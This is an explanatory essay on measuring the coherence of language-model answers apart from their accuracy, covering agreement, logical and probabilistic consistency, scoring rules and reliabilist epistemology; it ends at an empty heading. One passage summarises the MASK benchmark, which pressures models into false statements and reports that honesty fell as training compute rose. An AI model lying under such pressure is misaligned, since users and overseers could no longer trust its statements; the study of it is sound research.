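# Can the coherence of a language model's answers be measured separately from their accuracy?

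## What do coherence and accuracy mean for a model's answers?

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. Accuracy is how close its answers are to the truth. Coherence is how well the answers fit together, judged without checking which are true. Researchers have tests for both, but it is an open question how far a coherence test measures anything that an accuracy test would not.

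Suppose someone asks a model five questions about Nairobi, the capital of Kenya, each in a new conversation so that the model can't see its earlier answers. Here are four ways the answers might come out.

| Question | Kenya sheet | Peru sheet | Kenya sheet with a slip | Peru sheet with a slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Nairobi in Kenya? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Is Nairobi in Africa? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
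| Is Nairobi outside Africa? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is Nairobi in Peru? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is Nairobi in South America? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Correct answers | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Do the answers fit together? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Every answer on the Peru sheet is wrong, but the sheet contains no contradiction. The Kenya sheet with a slip is nearly all true, yet it puts Nairobi both inside and outside Africa. In the last column, the slip corrects one error on the Peru sheet. This makes the sheet more accurate, because the slip is its only correct answer, but less coherent, because Nairobi is now neither inside Africa nor outside it.

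### Scoring against the truth

For yes-or-no answers, accuracy is the share that are correct. When a model answers with a probability instead, the usual measure is how far that probability is from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if it is false. The Brier score squares this distance, so lower scores are better. A model that gives 90% to "Nairobi is in Africa" scores 0.01 on that claim, and one that gives 90% to "Nairobi is outside Africa" scores 0.81.

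Calibration is a different property of probabilities. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the claims it rates at 70% are true, and likewise for other values. Two of the five claims about Nairobi are true, so a model that gave 40% to every one of them would be perfectly calibrated on this set, even though its answers wouldn't distinguish the true claims from the false ones. Its average Brier score would be 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% throughout. It would also be incoherent, since 40% for "in Africa" and 40% for "outside Africa" add up to 80% instead of 100%. Measuring calibration, like measuring accuracy, requires an answer key.

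### Four kinds of coherence

Researchers have no settled vocabulary for coherence. In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly accepted definition of consistency. Some researchers define it to suit their own experiment, and some don't define it at all. It helps to distinguish four things.

Agreement means giving the same answer when someone repeats, rewords or translates the question. Measuring it requires deciding what counts as the same answer. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) measures agreement by entropy, which is 0 bits when every repetition brings the same answer and grows as the answers vary more. In one case, the model Mistral Large gave three differently worded diagnoses. Counting each wording as a separate answer gave an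 entropy of 1.145 bits. Counting by clinical category gave 0, because all three diagnoses belonged to the same category. Neither figure measures whether the diagnosis was right.

Logical consistency concerns answers to different questions. A set of answers is consistent if they could all be true at once. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects the standard failures. LLaMa-2 70b answered "true" both to whether an albatross is an organism and to whether an albatross is not an organism, which breaks the rule for negation. Macaw, an older question-answering model, answered that a magpie is a bird and that birds have wings, but then that a magpie does not have wings. This breaks transitivity, the rule that two implications can be chained together. The survey also counts "factuality consistency", meaning fit with real-world knowledge, as a kind of logical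 consistency. For present purposes that is accuracy, so a score that includes it cannot show whether coherence is distinct from accuracy.

Probabilistic coherence means that answers given as probabilities obey the laws of probability. For example, the probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to 1, and no claim can be more probable than something it implies. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of a forecaster who puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. Whether or not that number is accurate, the forecaster must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the second figure is lower, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the inconsistency does not show which.

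The most demanding kind is systematic coherence, where answers support and explain one another as parts of one view. On the Peru sheet, for example, a single mistake about the country accounts for all five answers. A model that placed Nairobi in Peru, took copper for a gas and credited Mozart with *Hamlet* would be consistent, because such unrelated claims can hardly contradict one another, but none of its answers would support the others. Systematic coherence is much harder to quantify than contradiction. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) attempted this by giving a model 16 different prompts about the same uncertain fact, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. The researchers then tested whether one number, inferred from some of the responses, predicted the rest. For the most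 capable models, it predicted them well. They interpret the number as a degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence. "Belief" here means what an observer can treat the model as holding true, given its answers and behaviour, and implies nothing about inner experience.

Some papers use the word "coherence" for a different property, readable prose. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) instructs its judge model to score coherence from 0, for text that is not even valid English, to 100, for an answer that shows clear understanding of the question. The instructions add that a completely incorrect answer could still get 100. Every sheet in the table could therefore earn full marks, including the two that contradict themselves, since the judge sees one answer at a time. But the same instructions also require "no hallucinations" for the top score, which conflicts with ignoring accuracy because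 a hallucination is usually a kind of factual error. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, noticed this conflict in a rubric that a judge model had applied to their data, and had another model rescore 960 responses for intelligibility and connected ideas only. Of these, 872 got the top mark. Current models write readable prose nearly all the time, so a score of this kind is of little use for measuring whether their answers fit together.

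### Accurate answers and honest ones

A model's answers on an answer sheet may differ from what it believes. A model would be dishonest if it placed Nairobi in Kenya whenever it got a neutral question, but filled in a sheet placing Nairobi in Peru because its instructions rewarded that. A model that believed Nairobi was in Peru would be wrong but honest if it filled in the sheet the same way.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. The researchers ask a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and take a stable answer as its belief. They then use a separate prompt that pressures the model to state something false, and count the resulting statement as a lie if it contradicts the belief. They measure accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation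 of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The test depends partly on coherence, because when a model's neutral answers disagree with each other, the researchers record that it has no belief on the matter and therefore cannot lie about it.

Developers' documents mix these properties too. Anthropic writes in its published guidance that its Claude models should be "truthful", meaning that they sincerely assert only what they believe, which is honesty. It also wants them to be "calibrated", meaning that their uncertainty is based on evidence and sound reasoning, and that they convey no more or less confidence than they have. This last requirement compares the confidence a model expresses with the confidence it has, so a model could meet it and still be badly calibrated in the statistical sense.

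### Why one model gives several answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random with chances proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature, a setting the operator chooses. If "Yes" scores one point above "No" and no other token is possible, the draw gives "Yes" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. The model then uses the chosen token in computing the next scores, so an early draw can change the rest of the answer. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that this randomness alone allows a model to answer the same question inconsistently on different occasions. Some variation remains in practice even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the top-scoring token. *Defeating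 Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to how busy the server is. The number of requests a server processes together affects the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which can slightly change the sum. Wording and context also affect the answer, because the scores depend on all the text the model has received and written so far.

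Wording has a large effect on a model's answers even without random sampling. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions on facts and mathematics for 13 models, checked that the meaning had stayed the same, and switched sampling off. Average accuracy typically changed by 5 percentage points or less, but the answers to up to 23% of questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse, and up to 47% of the sets of rewordings drew conflicting answers. The model's own reasoning has a similar effect. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, then questioned several continuations of the same reasoning, and found that the model's inferred beliefs had shifted meaningfully as it reasoned.

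A model has no single definitive set of answers. A tester has to decide whether to repeat a question or reword it, and what temperature to use, and these choices affect the coherence score. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature can make a model look less consistent than it is, because it leads the model to produce tokens it would normally avoid.

### Why anyone wants to know

Checking accuracy requires the right answers, and often nobody has them. A forecast for next year can't be checked yet, and sometimes the model is better than the people who would mark it. Fluri and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far above human level, so no human can say what value it should assign to a difficult position. But any beginner knows that rotating or mirroring the board cannot change who is winning in a position without pawns or castling. In some such positions,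 doing so changed the program's estimated chance of winning by as much as 69%.

People hope that coherence can stand in for accuracy where there is no answer key, or at least supplement it. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested this on finance questions with known answers. They gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 altered versions of each question and scored how much the answers agreed, which was the only kind of coherence they measured. They then sorted 23,170 observations by level of agreement and correctness. Of these, 84.5% were correct with high agreement, 6.8% were correct with low agreement, 3.5% were incorrect with low agreement, and 5.2% were incorrect with high agreement.

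Agreement is a useful signal of accuracy: about 34% of the answers were wrong where agreement was low, compared with about 6% where it was high. But high agreement was so common that 60% of all the errors were among the high-agreement answers, where a filter based on agreement would have missed them. In more than three quarters of those cases, the model gave the identical wrong answer to every version of the question, so more repetition would not expose the error.

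### Three senses of "separately"

Whether coherence can be measured separately from accuracy depends on what "separately" means, and the word has at least three meanings here.

Measuring coherence separately from accuracy can mean measuring it without an answer key. Someone who has never heard of Nairobi can still see that answers placing it both inside and outside Africa contradict each other. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) has a model produce something with a required property, such as an example of a concept, and then has the same model judge whether its product has that property. The tester doesn't need to know which response is right, but does need to know how the questions are related. Saying that a city is in Peru but not in South America is a contradiction only to someone who knows that Peru is in South America, a fact that could itself have been on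 the answer key. Coherence tests vary a good deal in how much outside knowledge they require.

In a stricter sense, "separately" means that the two scores are *statistically independent*, so knowing the coherence score tells you nothing about the accuracy score. A measure can need no answer key and still be far from independent. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study comparing vision models with people, calculates how often two observers would match if they answered independently. If each is right 95% of the time, both are right in 90.25% of cases and both wrong in 0.25%, so they match in 90.5%. At 72% accuracy, they match in about 60%. Raw overlap of this sort therefore mostly restates accuracy. Mancoridis and Hitzig found a less direct relationship when they measured the self-consistency of ten language models. Scores on the source benchmarks did not explain the differences between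 models, but the more self-consistent models were more likely to repeat clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Self-consistency in their study was therefore far from a restatement of accuracy, but it was not independent of accuracy either.

Finally, "separately" can mean *changeable without changing accuracy*. Correlations don't settle whether an intervention can do this. Coherence and accuracy might rise together across models only because larger models do better on both, in which case making a given model more coherent need not make it more accurate. Removing a contradiction from an answer sheet can raise, lower or preserve the number of correct answers. The Kenya sheet with a slip has four correct answers, and its contradiction can be removed in three ways. Withdrawing "outside Africa" raises the score to five. Keeping "outside Africa" and withdrawing "in Kenya" and "in Africa"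 lowers it to two. Withdrawing "outside Africa" and "in Kenya" leaves it at four, with answers that place Nairobi elsewhere in Africa.

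## What do logic and probability already fix about the relation?

Answers that are all true are consistent, because facts cannot contradict one another. But consistent answers can also all be false, as the five answers on the Peru sheet are. A contradiction therefore proves that at least one of a model's answers is false, but the absence of contradictions does not establish how accurate they are. Logic and probability also set numerical limits on how far coherence and accuracy can diverge. These limits hold for any model and can be derived without an experiment.

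### Errors that a contradiction guarantees

When two answers contradict each other, at least one is false. Three or more answers can be inconsistent even if no two of them contradict each other. For example, any two of "Nairobi is in Kenya", "everything in Kenya is in Africa" and "Nairobi is not in Africa" could be true together, but all three could not. Such a set contains at least one error, and it may contain only one, however large it is.

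These errors add up when no two of the inconsistent sets share an answer. If a tester finds c such sets, each contains a different error, so the model has made at least c errors. Suppose a model answers 200 questions and the tester finds 15 contradictory pairs, with no answer in more than one pair. At least 15 answers are wrong, so the tester knows without an answer key that accuracy is at most 92.5%. Overlapping sets can't be counted this way because they may share an error. On the Kenya sheet with a slip, "outside Africa" contradicts both "in Africa" and "in Kenya", but a single error accounts for both contradictions.

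A more general way to get such a bound, which also handles overlaps, is to count the smallest number of answers that would have to change to make the whole sheet consistent. The correct sheet is consistent, so the model's sheet must contain at least that many errors. Both sheets with a slip need one change. The Kenya sheet with a slip contains exactly one error, but the Peru sheet with a slip contains four, so the bound can be far below the actual number of errors. Making the smallest repair doesn't always improve accuracy either. On the Peru sheet with a slip, it removes the only correct answer.

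An inconsistent set of answers can be more accurate on average than any consistent set. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, someone asks whether each ticket will win. Answering "no" every time is inconsistent with there being a winner, but it always gets 99 answers right. A consistent answerer has to say "yes" to exactly one ticket, which gets all 100 answers right one time in a hundred and 98 right otherwise, for an average of 98.02.

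Philosophers use lotteries of this kind to question whether reasonable beliefs must be consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out the problem in terms of accuracy. Suppose a true belief gains R points and a false one loses W points, with W larger than R. Believing two contradictory claims then scores at most R − W, which is below zero, so having no opinion on either is better. But believing of each of n tickets that it will lose scores (n − 1)R − W, which is above zero in a large enough lottery. Caring about accuracy is therefore a reason never to believe a contradictory pair, but not a reason to avoid every inconsistent set. The conflict disappears if the answers are probabilities, since giving each of the 100 tickets a 1% chance of winning is both coherent and sensible.

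### How much room accuracy leaves for agreement

Agreement has limits of its own. Let a tester put many yes-or-no questions to a model in two wordings each, and let the model get the same share a of them right in either wording. Call the share it gets right both times x. Then it gets a − x right in the first wording only and a − x in the second wording only, which leaves 1 − 2a + x wrong both times. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two wrong answers to it always match. Adding the cases where the answers match gives

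agreement = x + (1 − 2a + x) = 1 − 2a + 2x.

Suppose a model answers yes/no questions in two equivalent wordings, with accuracy a on each wording, and let x be the share of questions it answers correctly in both. The share of questions on which its two answers agree is then 1 − 2a + 2x. Agreement reaches 1 when x equals a, its largest possible value. Since x cannot be smaller than 0 or 2a − 1, agreement cannot fall below |2a − 1|. If the errors in the two wordings are independent, the expected value of x is a² and the expected agreement is a² + (1 − a)².

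| Accuracy in each wording | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement if errors are independent | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.905 | 1 |

At 50% accuracy, the rate at which a model gives the same answer to both wordings can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. At 95% accuracy, it must be between 90% and 100%. For any accuracy a above 50%, the width of this range is 2(1 − a), twice the error rate, so agreement can vary less and less independently of accuracy as accuracy approaches 100%.

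This makes raw agreement a poor basis for comparing models of different accuracy. A model that is 95% accurate in each wording has an agreement of at least 0.9, however its errors are distributed. A model that is 80% accurate reaches 0.9 only if three quarters of its errors in one wording recur in the other. If its errors were independent, only one in five would recur. At a fixed accuracy, agreement can rise only if the model makes more of its errors on the same questions in both wordings. Any test that adjusts agreement for accuracy needs a baseline, such as the agreement expected from independent errors.

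A tester who knows the agreement g but has no answer key can use the same limits to bound accuracy, which must lie between (1 − g)/2 and (1 + g)/2. If agreement is 0.6, for example, accuracy is between 20% and 80%. The range narrows as agreement falls. A model that always contradicts itself is right exactly half the time, because one answer in each pair has to be correct, while a model with perfect agreement could have any accuracy from 0 to 100%.

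Two of the assumptions are easy to relax. If accuracy differs between the wordings, agreement cannot be perfect. With accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7, for example, it lies between 0.5 and 0.9. If a question has many possible wrong answers, two wrong answers need not match, so the minimum agreement drops to zero for models that are right less than half the time. It stays at 2a − 1 for more accurate models.

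### Does accuracy imply consistency?

Patwardhan, Vaidya and Kundu (2025), in *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs*, write that accuracy implies consistency, and therefore that inconsistency implies inaccuracy, but that consistency does not imply accuracy. They count answers as consistent when they agree in meaning.

The last part of the rule is right. Their own tests include Bloom, an older model that always gave identical responses to the same prompt. It is perfectly consistent by their measure, however good or bad its responses are.

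Accuracy guarantees consistency only under two conditions, one of which is that accuracy is perfect. A model that is always right on a question with one right answer must always give the same answer. But a model that is right 95% of the time can still disagree with itself on as many as 10% of yes-or-no questions, and one that is right 80% of the time can do so on as many as 40%. Inconsistency therefore shows that accuracy is below 100%, but not necessarily that it is low.

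The other condition is that the question has only one right answer. Patwardhan and colleagues used 40 cybersecurity interview questions, and seven of these describe a situation and ask what to do. In one, an email from the reader's bank reports a problem with the account and gives a link for logging in. "Phone the bank" and "report the email and delete it" are both good advice, but they don't mean the same thing. The other 33 questions ask for information, such as what cryptography is, and have well-known answers. But they compared responses with four measures of textual similarity, some of them sensitive to the order of characters. On the strictest setting, GPT-4o mini was the only model with any information question that passed all four. It is hard to believe that the other models could not define cryptography correctly twice, so much of what the test picked up was presumably variation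 in wording.

When accuracy is less than perfect, improving it can make answers less consistent. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, a philosophical paper about reasoners with limited time and memory, gives an example with simple rules for judging which of two cities is larger. Each rule goes through a list of clues, such as whether a city has an airport, from the most to the least reliable. "Take the best" stops at the first clue that favours one city. A more cautious rule keeps a running tally and stops only when one city is two clues ahead. The cautious rule should usually be more accurate, because a single misleading clue at the top of the list no longer decides the answer.

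But the cautious rule can produce circular rankings. The paper scores three cities on five clues, with a higher score suggesting a larger city.

| Clue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Under the cautious rule, A comes out larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A. These three judgements cannot all be true. "Take the best" gives a consistent order, with C the largest, then B, then A. If the true order is A the largest, then B, then C, the consistent rule is wrong about all three pairs and the inconsistent one is right about two of them.

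### Incoherent credences are less accurate than they need be

A stronger result holds for credences (degrees of belief). If a model gives 60% to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain, its squared errors add up to (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. With 50% for each, the total would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The coherent pair is therefore closer to the truth by 0.02 in either case. This is also the squared distance between the two pairs, since each number differs by 0.1 and 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

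We can see why by plotting credence in rain on the horizontal axis and credence in no rain on the vertical axis. The truth is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between these points. The closest point on the line to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), and the path between them meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either possible truth is the squared distance to the line, 0.02, plus the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) to that truth, 0.50.

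The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that this holds for squared error with any number of claims. The coherent sets of credences are exactly the weighted averages of the possible truths, so they form a convex region. Moving an incoherent set to the nearest point in that region brings it closer to every possible truth. Its squared error falls by at least the squared distance moved, and with more than two possible truths, it can fall by more for some of them.

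Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, use two events, one of which implies the other. "Nairobi is in Kenya" and "Nairobi is in Africa" can serve as the two events. The first row of the table below has the paper's incoherent credences, which are higher for Kenya than for Africa. The second row has the nearest coherent set, the third has the paper's coherent alternative, and the last has another coherent set. The figures are total squared errors, so lower is better.

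| Credences (Kenya, Africa) | If Nairobi is in Kenya | If it is elsewhere in Africa | If it is outside Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 55% (incoherent) | 0.205 | 1.105 | 1.205 |
| 75%, 75% (nearest coherent) | 0.125 | 0.625 | 1.125 |
| 60%, 90% (coherent) | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| 10%, 10% (coherent) | 1.62 | 0.82 | 0.02 |

The squared distance between the incoherent credences in the first row and the coherent ones in the second is 0.08. Replacing the first row's credences with the second's reduces the error by 0.08, 0.48 or 0.08, depending on the facts, so the reduction is never smaller than the squared distance. The 60% and 90% pair also has a lower error than the incoherent pair in every column, but neither coherent pair has a lower error than the other in every column. The last row is coherent too, but in the actual world, where Nairobi is in Kenya, its error is almost eight times that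 of the incoherent pair.

De Finetti described the result as a game for money, in which a player reports numbers and pays a penalty that depends on their squared errors. A player whose numbers break the laws of probability could have paid less whatever happened. Some philosophers objected that losing money has nothing to do with whether one's beliefs are true. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, answered them by treating the penalty as a measure of inaccuracy. In Joyce's example, someone has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.2 in its negation. On the averaged Brier score, the penalty is 0.10 if the claim is true and 0.50 if it is false. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would reduce these to 0.09 and 0.49. The person's accuracy depends heavily on whether the claim is true, but 0.01 of the error is avoidable either way.

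The result depends on how one measures accuracy. Predd and colleagues proved it for every continuous "proper" scoring rule, meaning a rule under which people expect the lowest penalty from reporting the credence they really have. Squared error is proper. Someone with a credence of 0.6, for example, expects a penalty of 0.24 from reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 from reporting 0.65. Unsquared distance from the truth is not proper, because the same person expects a penalty of 0.48 from reporting 0.6 but only 0.47 from reporting 0.65. The result also fails under this measure. The 60% and 60% forecast is off by 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 whether or not it rains, and no other pair of numbers totals less than 1 in both cases. Joyce therefore argued at length for conditions that any reasonable measure of accuracy should meet.

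The guarantee also depends on which possibilities are listed. Someone who didn't know that Kenya is in Africa would add a fourth column to the table, for Nairobi being in Kenya but outside Africa. In that column, the 95% and 55% pair has an error of 0.305, and the 75% and 75% pair has an error of 0.625. With this person's list, the 95% and 55% pair would be coherent.

For a claim and its negation, the total squared error splits exactly in two. If the model gives p to the claim and q to the negation, the nearest coherent pair gives the claim p* = (p + 1 − q)/2, and

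squared error = (p + q − 1)²/2 + squared error of the nearest coherent pair.

A tester can work out the first term from the model's answers alone, but needs to know whether it rained to work out the second. Incoherence therefore measures inaccuracy that the model could have avoided without learning anything new about the weather, and a Brier score over both claims always includes it. The two terms can still vary independently. Credences of 95% for rain and 25% for no rain are as incoherent as 60% and 60%, with a first term of 0.02 in both cases. The total error for the 95% and 25% pair is 0.065 if it rains and 1.465 if it doesn't.

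### Degrees of incoherence

De Finetti's definition only classifies credences as coherent or incoherent. To compare two incoherent models, researchers need a measure of how incoherent each one is, and there is more than one way to define it.

In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) use bets to measure how incoherent a set of credences is. A bookmaker who gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The bookmaker pays $1.20 and gets back $1, a certain loss of 20 cents. Doubling the bets would double the loss without making the credences any more incoherent, so the researchers divide the loss by the size of the bets. Dividing by the sum of the two stakes, $2, gives a degree of incoherence of 0.1, and dividing by the larger stake, here $1, gives 0.2.

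The choice of scale can change the degree of incoherence by more than a factor of two. Suppose one bookmaker gives an impossible event a probability of 1% and another gives it 90%, so they pay 1 cent and 90 cents for a worthless ticket with a face value of one dollar. Dividing each bookmaker's loss by the face value gives degrees of incoherence of 0.01 and 0.9, but dividing it by the most that bookmaker could lose on the ticket gives 1 for both. A report that one model is more incoherent than another therefore means little unless the researchers say how they scaled the measure.

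De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, instead tie the measure to accuracy by looking for suitable combinations of an incoherence measure and an inaccuracy measure. If inaccuracy is measured by squared error, the natural measure of incoherence is the squared distance to the nearest coherent set of credences, which is 0.02 for the rain forecast. This is the largest reduction in error that is guaranteed whether or not it rains. For any pair of credences about rain and no rain, the errors in the two cases average at least 0.50, so no pair can improve on the forecast's error of 0.52 by more than 0.02 in both.

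Moving incoherent credences even part of the way towards the nearest coherent set makes them more accurate. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* gives the example of credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails, which have a total error of 0.68 however the coin lands. Raising both to 0.21 reduces the error to 0.6682, raising them to 0.22 reduces it to 0.6568, and it continues to fall until it reaches 0.50 when both are 0.5. However, not every reduction in incoherence improves accuracy. De Bona and Staffel conclude that aiming for more accuracy is compatible with aiming for less incoherence, but not equivalent to it.

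Rankings by degree of incoherence can also be unstable. Babic's *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* describes two people with incoherent credences about a coin's bias, one more incoherent than the other. They watch the same toss and revise their credences by the same standard rule. Their ranking stays the same if the coin lands heads but reverses if it lands tails. Babic objects that a verdict on how rational two people are shouldn't depend on luck. The objection is less serious if the goal is only to measure how much avoidable error a set of credences contains at a given moment. But the example is a reason not to treat a single incoherence score as a fixed trait of a model, which may take in new evidence with every prompt.

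### Which coherent set?

The theorem guarantees that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is more accurate, but not that every coherent set is. An obvious way to repair 60% for rain and 60% for no rain is to lower the second number to 40%. That change reduces the error from 0.52 to 0.32 if it rains, but increases it to 0.72 if it stays dry. The only coherent pairs certain to improve on the original put the chance of rain between about 49% and 51%.

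The best way to correct incoherent probabilities may not be one that is certain to reduce their error. Konek discusses an example from Easwaran, Fitelson and Joyce in which Joshua knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads. He correctly gives heads 20%, but he also gives tails 20%. Moving to the nearest coherent pair, 50% and 50%, is certain to reduce his error from 0.68 to 0.50. Yet given what he knows, he should give heads 20% and tails 80%. That pair isn't certain to be an improvement, because its error would be 1.28 if the coin landed heads, but its error would be 0.08 on tails and 0.32 on average for this coin. Every coherent pair that is certain to reduce Joshua's error gives heads between about 42% and 58%, which his evidence doesn't support.

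Fitelson, in *Round Table on Coherence (Part II)*, describes this sort of problem as an "evidential gap" in arguments like Joyce's. Joyce replies, in a passage Konek quotes, that pointing out a better set of credences is not the same as recommending it. The weather in Churchill, in northern Manitoba, is better in every season than the weather at Vostok, in Antarctica, but that is no reason to move to Churchill. Joshua should instead look at the evidence again. This reply defends the theorem but limits its use, because the theorem then shows that something is wrong with incoherent credences without showing what to replace them with.

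The wrong repair can also lead to worse decisions. Konek gives Joshua a choice between two bets. The first pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and the second loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. With a 20% credence in heads, Joshua picks the second bet, which is worth 4.6 on average with this coin. After moving to 50% and 50%, Joshua would pick the first, which is worth only 3.8. The new credences are coherent and certain to be more accurate overall, but the credence in heads was right before the move and is now wrong.

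## What does reliabilism say about single beliefs, processes and whole belief sets?

We can use logic to find a contradiction on an answer sheet without knowing where the answers came from, but many philosophers think their origin matters. Suppose one person looks up Nairobi in an atlas, while another tosses a coin to choose between Kenya and Peru, gets Kenya, and works out the rest. Both end up with the Kenya sheet, so their answers are equally accurate and coherent, but only the first person seems entitled to them. Reliabilists explain the difference by the methods used, since looking places up in an atlas usually leads to true beliefs and tossing a coin doesn't.

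"Reliable" here means usually right. In engineering and psychology it often means repeatable, so a scale that always reads two kilograms too high counts as reliable. Agreement between a model's answers measures reliability only in the second sense.

### Goldman's two clauses

Process reliabilism, the standard version of the theory, comes from Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Philosophers call a belief justified if the believer is entitled to hold it, whether or not it is true. Goldman wanted to explain what makes a belief justified without using terms such as "evidence" or "good reasons", which would themselves need explaining. He began by comparing ways of forming beliefs. Guesswork, wishful thinking and hasty generalisation lead to unjustified beliefs and often produce errors, while perception, memory and careful reasoning lead to justified beliefs and mostly produce truths.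 Beliefs are also better justified when they are formed in ways that are less likely to produce errors. Someone who sees a mountain goat clearly from 30 yards is less likely to be wrong than someone who glimpses it far away, and is better justified in believing it is there.

For Goldman, a true belief can be unjustified. He imagines a man called Nelson who believes a complex mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning. Nelson's belief could not have been false, but it isn't justified. A justified belief can also be false, because a process can be reliable without being perfect. Goldman sets no exact threshold for reliability, and he doesn't require believers to know that their processes are reliable.

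The theory has two main clauses. Under the base clause, a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, such as perception, that doesn't start from other beliefs. Reasoning and memory need a second clause, because even perfect reasoning can produce falsehoods if it starts from false premises. Goldman calls a process *conditionally reliable* if enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. A belief that results from such a process is justified if the beliefs the process started from are justified.

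A belief reached by good inference is therefore only as justified as its premises. The person with the coin reasons correctly from "Nairobi is in Kenya" to "Nairobi is in Africa", but the second belief is no better justified than the first. The same would be true if the coin had come up for Peru. By contrast, someone misled by a misprint in a normally accurate atlas has a justified but false belief, because it is reasonable to trust such an atlas even on the one occasion when it is wrong.

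| Source of the first answer | Are the five answers true? | Do they fit together? | Are they justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good atlas | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Good atlas with a misprint | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coin that chooses Kenya | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coin that chooses Peru | No | Yes | No |

All four sets are coherent, but neither their coherence nor their accuracy determines whether they are justified, so a coherent set can consist entirely of unjustified beliefs.

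Goldman also describes a weaker kind of justification, which he calls "Terminal-Phase Reliabilism". People have it when they reason soundly from everything they already believe, even if some of those beliefs were unjustified, because they have done as well as they could from that starting point. Goldman thinks knowledge requires more, since the belief's whole history must be sound. A test of logical consistency can at best cover this last phase of reasoning, because it compares answers only with one another and not with the process that produced the first of them.

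Often it can't show even that much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives the example of Jones, who sees a blue jay in her back yard and so has good grounds to believe that there is an animal there. But if she believes it only because a notorious liar told her so, her belief isn't based on those grounds and isn't justified. Likewise, answers can support one another even if none of them is based on another. In the Nairobi test, each question came in a new conversation, so the model could not have inferred "in Africa" from its earlier answer "in Kenya". If the answers fit together, it must be because of something they share, such as the model's training.

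### History against the present state

Goldman's theory is historical, because whether a belief is justified depends on how it came about. He contrasts it with "current time-slice" theories, such as coherentism, in which justification depends only on the believer's state at the moment. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with the person's other beliefs, and they offer their own reasons for thinking that such fit is a sign of truth.

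Sosa's *The Raft and the Pyramid* gave the debate its best-known images. In the pyramid, some beliefs form a base and the others rest on them. The raft has no base, and the ties between beliefs hold it together. Goldman accepts that his theory resembles the pyramid, except that its base consists of the past processes that first brought in beliefs from outside. The believer may have long forgotten these processes.

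The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) retells an example of Goldman's that shows why a belief's past might matter. Sally read about the health benefits of broccoli in a reputable newspaper last year and has since forgotten where she read it. Her belief that broccoli is healthy still seems justified. It would seem much less justified if she had read the same story in an untrustworthy source, even though all her other current beliefs could be the same. A language model that answers without looking anything up is in a similar position. Training on a text changes the numbers that determine the model's answers, but the model can't go back and consult the text. Two models could therefore give the same answers, and get the same coherence score, after learning from sources of very different quality.

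### Why a set of answers has no reliability of its own

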